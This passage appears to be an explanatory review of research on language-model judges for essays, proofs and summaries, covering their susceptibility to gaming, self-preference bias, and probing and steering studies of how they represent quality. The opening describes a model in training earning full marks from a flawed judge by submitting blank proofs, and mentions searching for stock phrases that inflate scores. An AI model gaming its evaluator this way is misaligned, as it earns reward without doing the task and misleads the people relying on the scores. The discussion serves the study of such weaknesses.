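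A judge that gives full marks to a blank answer is dangerous in training, even if it rarely does so. A model that is bad at proofs gains little by improving slightly, but would get full marks by writing nothing. Using several judges helps only if the developers combine their marks sensibly. If three judges give a blank answer 7, 0 and 0, the median is 0, but the mean is 2.3, which is more than many honest attempts at an olympiad problem would earn. Developers could also train the judge on blank answers labelled as failures. That should fix the fault, but it wouldn't show that the judge had learned what a proof is for, since a simple rule against blank answers would have the same effect.

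### Judges that favour their own writing

A model could also get high marks by writing like the judge. Early studies of self-preference counted how often a judge chose its own answer over another model's. This is a poor measure of bias, because a strong model's own answers may often be better.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate a judge model's bias toward its own answers from real differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with "gold" judgments of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of about equal quality, so that quality can't explain the judge's choice.

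Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a judge may wrongly choose its own answer without favouring itself. A judge that got a question wrong probably doesn't know how to answer it, and may be guessing when it compares two answers. The researchers therefore took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's, and measured how much less likely the judge was to choose the replacement. They count only this difference as self-preference.

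| Judge and task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47% | −23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 31% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 39% | 7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 65% | 23 points |

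The first two judges were less likely to choose their own bad answers than other models' bad answers, although a simple count would have made them look biased toward their own. Across 37,448 comparisons, matching bad answers in this way removed about nine-tenths of the apparent self-preference, but it remained substantial for some of the larger models. The matching is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad, and because other language models decided which answer was worse on the more subjective tasks.

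The result indicates that many of these judges don't show favouritism, but a judge that picks a wrong answer half the time because it can't solve the problem is still unreliable. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work may also reflect poor judgment rather than favouritism.

A judge could favour its own style without recognising itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that link self-preference to the probability a judge assigns to a text. A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing and to that of closely related models. If a judge rates text it finds predictable as good, it will favour both. This would be an unusual surface preference, because no visible feature of the text, such as length, would reveal it. *Who Judges Matters* tests preferences between model families and never has a judge score its own output, so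 any favouritism it finds can't depend on a judge recognising its own answers.

### Judges that resisted

Other researchers have found that simple tricks fail on recent judges. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a scoring system for short answers about situations at work and college, such as how two friends leading a group project could settle a disagreement. GPT-5 models check each answer for relevant features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Writing skill isn't supposed to count. The table shows what happened when the researchers altered 545 answers.

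| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence restating the situation | 3.12 |
| Add a stock promise to be respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Use the answer for a different question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Use the answer for a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Repeating the answer lowered the score, but Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study in which repetition raised the scores from an earlier kind of system by 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. Spelling mistakes barely affected the score until about a third of the characters were wrong. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, which has an interest in the result, but their findings agree with the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, in which the 2026 judges were resistant to padding.

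The gain from the stock promise was small but deserves attention. Promising to be respectful is a proxy for being able to handle a disagreement, and it takes a student no effort. The researchers tried one such sentence. A coaching company could try hundreds, keep those that raise the score most and combine them. Walsh and Ivan recommend studying such combinations. They found, reassuringly, that several obvious tricks don't work, but they didn't search for the ones that work best.

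The most confident report from practice comes from Christodoulou and Wheadon, who write that Christodoulou has tried to think like a hacker and can't find any way to win an undeserved top mark from their AI judges. This is a considerable change from January 2025, when their company had found a 2024 model easy to mislead. But she had only thought through possible methods, and the company had yet to run its adversarial tests. Its reviews of disagreements between people and the AI, which according to Eedi covered 400,000 pieces of student writing, can't replace those tests, because most of those students had no reason to game the judge. A judge that can be gamed would probably still look fine on a sample of ordinary drafts.

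The company keeps people involved partly for this reason. People make 10% of the judgments, which is enough for two of them to see every piece of writing. Christodoulou thinks students are much less likely to try to game the system if they know a person will read their work.

Redesigning the judging procedure can also help. *HoWToBench* (2026) took 50 pieces of writing by language models and dropped passages, repeated paragraphs or changed the genre, for example by turning a piece into a poem. Its redesigned judge, Tree of Writing, lowered its scores for all three kinds of damage, while a more ordinary LLM judge was vulnerable to them. But the researchers again chose the damage in advance, so a judge that passes may still have weaknesses that only somebody searching for high scores would find.

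### Whether being fooled shows a lack of understanding

Polished writing sways people as well. In a study by Trüb and colleagues, trainee teachers let spelling and vocabulary influence their marks for grammar, and Walsh and Ivan cite research in which spelling errors changed trained raters' scores. In the Cambridge-led study of psychology essays, academics gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had richer vocabulary, as the models did. On these points, the models seem to differ from people mostly in degree. If giving higher marks for fancy words showed that a model doesn't understand essays, it would show the same about many teachers.

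People who understand what makes work good can still be fooled. Forgers have deceived museum curators, and good referees have accepted false proofs. Someone who can make enough attempts will probably find a piece of work that a given judge overrates.

Which fakes succeed is more informative than the fact that some do. A forgery that deceives a curator has most of the visible qualities of the real painting, and a false proof that deceives a referee usually has many correct steps, so a judge can make these mistakes and still know what to look for. One of the three models marked an empty proof as complete, though the other two marked it correctly. An empty proof has no merits to overrate, and no competent examiner would call a blank page complete, so this failure looks different in kind from being swayed by polish.

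Another defence people have is noticing when others exploit them. A teacher might be impressed by the first essay that cites a Stanford study, but by the tenth she will look the study up, and she may stop giving credit for citations she hasn't checked. She can do this because she knows that citations are meant to support claims. A model that marks each essay separately can't detect the pattern, however well it understands citations. Many schools may also use the same model, so a trick that works at one can work at all of them, whereas a trick that fools one teacher may fail with the next. These differences make gaming a model more rewarding, but they come from how people use models and don't show what the models understand.

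An experimenter could test whether a model judging essays notices when they earn high marks without good work. A second model would write the essays and learn from the judge's marks over many rounds, while teachers marked a sample from each round without knowing which round it came from. This would produce a curve like those of Gao and colleagues, with teachers in place of the gold model. If the judge's marks kept rising after the teachers' marks began to fall, the experimenter would show the judge a batch of the essays it had marked highest and ask whether they deserved their marks. A judge that understood the purpose of its criteria should identify what had gone wrong, such as the same invented expert appearing in every essay. It should then give lower marks to new essays that use the trick, without marking down those that cite real evidence.

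## What models represent about quality internally

A judge could grade well and resist every trick tried on it so far without responding to the merit of the work. Because of this possibility, Block wanted to know how a machine produces its answers as well as what they are. Since late 2025, several research groups have looked for signs of quality in models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer.

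These results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that researchers can read a text's quality from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model represents each criterion, such as grammar or argument, separately rather than as part of one general impression. The strongest is that the model uses these representations when it chooses a mark. Whether the model understands its criteria depends mainly on this third claim, which has the least evidence.

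### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models score news summaries. They recorded each model's activations at the end of its instructions, just before it gave a score, because the activations should by then contain whatever the model had computed about the summary.

A probe predicts some property of the text from these activations. In the simplest kind, the predicted mark is

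b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>,

where each x is an activation, and researchers choose b and the weights w to fit texts whose marks they know. If a model had only two activations, b was 0 and the weights were 2 and −1, a text with activations of 3 and 1 would get 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Gemma 3, one of the judges, has 5,376 activations at each layer. A probe with more weights than it has marked texts can reproduce any set of marks, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on texts it was not fitted to.

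A single activation often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder gets round this by writing the list of activations as a sum of many features,

x ≈ f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … ,

where each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that feature in this text. Its developers train it to reproduce the activations while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. For Gemma 3, Haldar and colleagues used one with 16,384 features, and only 132 to 152 of them were ever active when the model judged a given criterion. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most.

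Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Suppose researchers have some good essays and copies with damaged grammar. They subtract the model's average activations on the damaged copies from its average on the originals, which gives a direction from bad grammar towards good. They then add a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model marks an essay, and check whether the mark rises. To detect small changes, they calculate the expected mark, which is the average of all the possible marks weighted by their probabilities. If a 3 and a 4 are each 50% likely, the expected mark is 3.5. If steering raises the probability of a 4 to 70%, the expected mark rises to 3.7.

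### Why a readable property may not affect the mark

Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that a probe can recover information from a model's activations that has no influence on the output, much as an examiner can notice the colour of a student's ink without letting it affect the mark. Hewitt and Liang had earlier warned that a probe's accuracy means little unless the probe does much worse on a control task, in which the labels are unrelated to the text. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) applied both warnings to essay marking.

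One simple control is to shuffle the marks among the essays and fit the probe again. If the probe predicts the shuffled marks as well as the real ones, it has found nothing. But shuffling breaks the link between marks and length as well as between marks and merit, so a probe that detects only length would still pass. Researchers also need to compare the probe with a predictor that uses only surface features, and to test it on texts where those features don't predict merit.

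Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the model's activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations. If adding a direction raises the mark, that is useful evidence but not conclusive, because a large change may affect the model in a way that no real essay would. The evidence would be stronger if the marks changed as expected when researchers removed the direction, or swapped that part of the activations between a good essay and a bad one.

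### Predicting marks for new essay questions

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, fitted probes to six open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the standard collection of American school essays. They fitted the probes on essays answering seven of the collection's eight questions and tested them on the eighth, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning what a good answer to that question contains. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a part of a layer that gathers information from other positions in the text. Llama 2, for example, has 1,024 heads.

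Probes on the best heads in Qwen3-8B reached an average QWK of 0.65 with the human marks. This overstates how well they would do on new essays, because Chi and colleagues chose the best head by its results on the test essays. They acknowledge this and say the figures therefore don't show that their method beats earlier scorers. As a rough illustration, if 1,024 equally good heads each had an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top-scoring head would appear about 0.065 better than it was.

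Chi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the instructions. With the full instructions, the best heads in Llama 2 reached 0.65. This fell to 0.58 without the essay question, 0.54 without the request to evaluate the essay, and 0.53 with only the essay. The request may have led the model to work out something about quality that it otherwise wouldn't. But removing it also moved the researchers' reading from the end of an instruction to the last word of the essay, which may be a worse place to find a summary of the whole. Most of the predictive information was still available without any request to judge the essay.

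Zuo, You and colleagues (2026), in *From Texts to Scores*, found much the same in eight models and three collections, one of them in Portuguese. Information about quality built up gradually across the layers and partly carried over to new essay questions. Probes that could combine activations in more complex ways than a weighted sum did little better than simple ones. They also identified single "essay scoring neurons" whose activity correlates strongly with the marks and responds to targeted intervention. This goes further than probing, but a neuron that tracked length would also correlate with the marks, and changing that neuron might well change the marks.

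Essay length is a serious alternative explanation for any such result, because it predicts the human scores in the American collection so well. Similar students also wrote the essays in all eight sets, so a probe could do well on a new question by relying on writing habits that go with high marks among those students.

### Probes that fail on new collections

A more demanding test uses texts from different students, tasks and markers. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) used 6,049 texts by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. The probes had to predict each learner's level, from beginner to advanced. The seven models were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison, so they were not judges. As a baseline, the researchers trained a predictor on three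 surface features: text length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Test texts | Probes, average QWK | Surface features only |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collections as the training texts | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| From a collection left out of training | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On a new collection, the probes did barely better than three counts. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had mostly learned characteristics of the collections. For instance, 96% of the texts in the Italian collection are at one of two neighbouring levels, so a probe could make a good guess at a text's level just by recognising Italian.

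The models may still represent something about proficiency despite this failure. For most collections, leaving one out also removed its language from the training data. The collections also assign levels differently. One of the Portuguese collections uses the level of the learner's course, so a strong student in an elementary class would count as elementary. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of those labels. The result does show that a high score on familiar data is poor evidence of a general representation of quality, and that Chi and colleagues' test with new questions was fairly easy.

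Grammaticality is one property that passes stricter tests. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used pairs of sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Their probe was the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They counted it as successful only if it beat a probe fitted to shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. They also tested it just before the word that made a sentence ungrammatical, where there should be nothing to detect, and it stayed within three points of the shuffled-label probe. Probes fitted to one kind of error often worked on others, and properties that correlate with grammaticality, such as plausibility, couldn't fully explain the results.

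Nobody has done as much for the quality of an argument, partly because the test material is harder to make. Changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical without altering much else, but an argument can fail in many ways, and most repairs also change its length or vocabulary. An equivalent test would train a probe to distinguish paragraphs with relevant citations from those with irrelevant ones, then check whether it also distinguishes essays that answer strong objections from those that answer weak ones.

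### Signs of a successful paper

The labels that a probe learns to predict may be a poor measure of quality. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) measured a paper's quality by its citations and two rankings of its journal. They took titles and abstracts from a collection of 38,639 computer science papers and, for each measure, kept only the top and bottom quarters. Two Gemma 2 models wrote a three-sentence summary of each paper, and a sparse autoencoder turned their activations into features. A decision tree, which sorts items through a series of yes-or-no questions, then used the features to predict which quarter a paper came from. It was right 65% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

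One of the features it relied on for citations responded to surveys and literature reviews, which tend to collect many citations. Others responded to the names of technologies such as big data and cloud computing, and one was probably related to text length. McCoubrey and colleagues describe the features as capturing dimensions of scientific quality, though they accept that citations are an imperfect proxy. They also suggest that many of the features respond to traits that make a paper easier to find. A fashionable topic helps a paper get cited whether or not its conclusions follow from its data, so these features are closer to Page's proxes than to the qualities a referee should reward.

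The models in this experiment were summarising rather than judging, so the result shows what information about a paper's success someone can extract from them, but not whether they would use any of it to assess the paper.

### Whether each criterion has its own representation

Haldar and colleagues studied judging more directly. Their two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each had about 27 billion parameters. Each scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts had already rated the same summaries.

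For each criterion, the researchers looked for features that were active unusually often on good summaries or on bad ones. If a share π of all the summaries are good, and a share p of those that activate a feature are good, they measured the difference as

h = 2(arcsin √p − arcsin √π).

If 60% of all the summaries are good but only 40% of those that activate a feature are good, then h is −0.40, and the feature tracks something associated with bad summaries. The researchers kept a feature if its h was above 0.2 or below −0.2 and a statistical test showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. This left between 42 and 87 features for each criterion. With shuffled ratings, the same procedure found only 2 to 5.

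To see whether the criteria had different features, Haldar and colleagues split the summaries in half and selected features for each criterion separately in each half. For the same criterion, the overlap between the two sets was 86% of the smaller set in Gemma 3 and 83% in Qwen 3.5. For different criteria, the overlap was 62% and 40%. So the judges' activations contain more than a single signal of good or bad.

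But the experts' ratings may account for some of this separation. If the experts penalised broken sentences under fluency and wrong dates under consistency, a feature for broken sentences would correlate with fluency ratings and a feature for wrong dates with consistency ratings, even if the model ignored its instructions. It would help to record a judge's activations while it scores coherence and train a probe to predict the experts' fluency ratings from them. If the judge applies each criterion separately, this probe should do worse than one trained on activations recorded while the judge scores fluency.

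In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features tracked bad summaries than good ones. For consistency in Gemma 3, 66 features tracked bad summaries and 21 tracked good ones. The judges may represent quality largely as the absence of flaws, but Haldar and colleagues offer two other explanations. Three of the four criteria are written as lists of things to penalise. Good summaries also greatly outnumber bad ones on most criteria, which makes it easier for a feature that tracks flaws to reach a large h. Qwen 3.5 had more features for good summaries on coherence, where the numbers of good and bad summaries were nearly equal.

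Nobody knows what most of these features respond to. An online catalogue has automatically generated descriptions of Gemma 3's features, and those for the selected features mention numbers and computer code, not anything like coherence or relevance. The descriptions may be wrong, but no one can yet identify a feature in these judges that represents a contradiction between the summary and the article.

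Other evidence suggests that criteria overlap heavily. Chi and colleagues calculated a direction for each trait that the human markers had scored, such as organisation or word choice, and compared the directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was high for most essay questions, often above 0.8. They conclude that models adapt their perspective to the trait, but with similarities this high, the perspective probably changes little. The overlap may come from the human marks, since a student who gets a high mark for one trait usually gets a high mark for the others.

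### Probes that beat the judge's own score

Haldar and colleagues then fitted probes to the selected features and compared the probes' predictions with the judges' own scores on 320 held-out summaries. They measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like QWK, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Criterion | Gemma 3, own score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, own score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
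|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, though the differences for relevance were small enough to be due to chance. For fluency, surface statistics of the summaries reached an alpha of at most 0.14, so they can't explain the results.

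The negative figures for fluency may mean only that the judges were harsh, not that they had the standard backwards. Suppose the experts give four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. Both put the summaries in the same order, yet alpha is −0.47. The instructions required a fluent summary to have no formatting problems, and every summary in the collection is in lower case. Haldar and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the negative figures. If so, the judges applied the criterion literally, while the experts overlooked a fault that all the summaries shared and that hardly stops anyone reading them.

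Harshness is only part of the explanation. The researchers also fitted a probe to the judge's output, which corrects for harshness. Agreement improved but was still lower than with the probe that used the features. The activations therefore contained information about fluency that was missing from the score.

The probe learned from 1,280 expert ratings and the judge had seen none, so the probe's results don't show that the judge knew how good the summaries were and failed to report it. The judge's activations might contain only features that affect quality, such as whether a sentence breaks off, and the probe might have learned from the experts how much each one matters. Gemini 3 Pro may similarly have been better at finding mistakes in the high-school mathematics than at judging how much they mattered.

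Two other studies give reasons for caution about hidden knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer questions correctly. On standard tests, probes fitted to another model's activations did about as well as probes fitted to the model's own, probably because they were picking up something about the questions that any model would represent. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write answers in the ordinary way, ten features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do.

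The same study shows how to design a better test. A model reads a series of moves by an ant on a grid, followed by a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the right answers to other problems, so the position alone gives no clue, and a control given only the position scored exactly 0.5, which is chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59. The probe must therefore have found the result of some computation in the model. For summaries, a comparable check would fit the same probe to a different model that had read the summaries without being asked to judge them. If that probe did as well, the original probe's accuracy would not show that the judging model had formed a judgment missing from its output.

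Haldar and colleagues report a correlation and don't claim that the judges use the features. They say that showing this would require steering.

### Steering one criterion at a time

Huang and colleagues used steering on 25 open models marking answers from an English test for university students in Taiwan. The 75 answers included short factual answers, emails giving an opinion, and essays. At each model's best layer, probes accounted for an average of 77% of the variation in the overall human marks for the essays, compared with 43% for the short answers. By the final layer, the signal had usually weakened by about a third, and in some cases the predictions were worse than guessing the average mark. So information about the human mark may be present partway through a model but have little to do with the mark the model gives.

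To find a direction for each criterion, the researchers took 26 good answers and had a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, spoil each one on a single criterion at a time. For example, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" when the model spoiled the grammar, and "Three tuors will be given" when it spoiled the spelling. Two trained raters compared each of the 104 spoiled answers with its original, and both named the intended criterion every time. This shows that the main fault was recognisable, but the answers may also have changed in other ways.

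In the emails and essays, the criteria had partly separate directions. After a correction for noise, the similarity was 0.49 between the directions for grammar and vocabulary, and −0.10 between those for grammar and relevance of the argument, which were essentially unrelated. In the short answers, the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable, perhaps because a misspelling often looks like a grammatical error.

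Huang and colleagues then steered the models while the models marked the spoiled answers. They reasoned that if a model used separate representations of the criteria, pushing it towards good grammar should raise the mark of an answer with bad grammar more than other pushes would. Pushing along the direction for the spoiled criterion raised the expected mark for five of the six criteria, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, but pushing along the direction for a different criterion worked almost as well. The matching direction's advantage was 0.007 points, about 2% of the effect. The advantage was also about 2% among the seven models whose marks agreed best with the human ones.

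The relevance of the argument was the exception among the six criteria, because its direction was among the most distinct but steering along it had no detectable effect on the mark. Steering on spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. This gives some support to the surface hypothesis, because these models seem to have represented whether an argument was relevant without giving it any weight. However, the relevance direction came from only 12 pairs of essays, so it may have been a poor estimate of how the models represent relevance.

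The 2% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers measured only the overall mark. Suppose a judge scores grammar and vocabulary separately and averages the two. Raising its grammar score by one point raises the overall mark by half a point, and so does raising its vocabulary score by one point, whichever of the two someone had made worse. We would therefore expect near-equal effects from a judge that forms a single general impression, but also from one that scores the criteria separately and then averages them.

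The researchers' further checks don't fully settle this. When they removed from each direction the part shared by all the criteria in a task, the remainder no longer raised the mark, which suggests a single shared control. But all the directions raise the mark, so removing the shared part may have removed that effect even from a judge that represents the criteria separately. When they removed only the overlap between two criteria at a time, both remainders still raised the mark, by 0.19 and 0.18 points more than a random direction did.

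A clearer experiment would have the model mark each criterion separately. If steering towards good grammar raised the grammar mark by half a point but barely changed the vocabulary mark, the model would have separate controls for the two. If it raised both marks equally, the single general impression would be the better explanation.

Even a clear result would apply only to models like these. All 25 were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters. They weren't good markers, as the median correlation between a model's marks and the human ones was 0.41 and none reached 0.8. Models used as judges in practice have had much more training, which may or may not teach them to separate criteria. Huang and colleagues chose base models so that later studies could measure the effect of that training.

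Human markers show the halo effect too, so blurred criteria wouldn't distinguish models from people either. The models may have failed to separate the criteria, or they may have learned accurately from people who don't separate them. The study can't show which, because the 75 answers came with only an overall human mark. Researchers could find out by collecting human marks on each criterion and comparing how strongly the criteria correlate in the human and model marks.

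### What a representation of purpose would look like

A model could have a separate direction for every criterion and still represent only the criteria's wording. A feature that was active whenever a report had at least 30 measurements would accurately represent "uses at least 30 measurements", but it would be active even if all the measurements were of a single sunflower. A representation of the criterion's purpose would have to depend on whether the measurements suit the student's question.

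Haldar and colleagues write that none of the work they review examines whether a model acting as a judge represents the criterion it has been given. They have begun to study this, as have Huang and colleagues, but neither group varied what a criterion was for. No published study seems to have looked inside a model for a representation of a standard's purpose.

The two sunflower reports would be good material for one, because the better report depends on the exercise.

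| | Exercise: estimate the average height in the garden | Exercise: practise averaging a long list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 measurements of one sunflower | Defeats the purpose | Serves the purpose |
| One measurement of each of 12 sunflowers | Serves the purpose | Defeats the purpose |

As with the positions on the ant's grid, neither the report nor the exercise alone determines the answer. A probe that detected only which report the model was marking, or only which exercise, would be right half the time. If the model represented the two only as separate directions, a simple probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, because no weighted sum of the two fits all four. If a simple probe got all four right, the model itself must have combined the report with the exercise. A more flexible probe could combine them itself, so its success would be much weaker evidence that the model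 had.

The probe should also work on a criterion it wasn't fitted to. Researchers could fit it on many exercises about measurement and test it on citations, where the same two sources might support one claim and be irrelevant to another. If the probe failed, the model might still understand each purpose separately, but the test would provide no evidence of a general representation of whether work does what it is supposed to do.

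The last step is to test whether the mark depends on this representation. The researchers would have the model mark the report on one sunflower twice by the same criterion, once as an estimate for the garden and once as practice in averaging. They would then copy the part of the activations that the probe relies on from one run into the other. If this moved the mark most of the way towards the other run's mark, and copying other parts of the same size made little difference, the model would be marking by whether the report served its purpose. If the mark didn't move, the model would represent which report suited the exercise but mark by something else.
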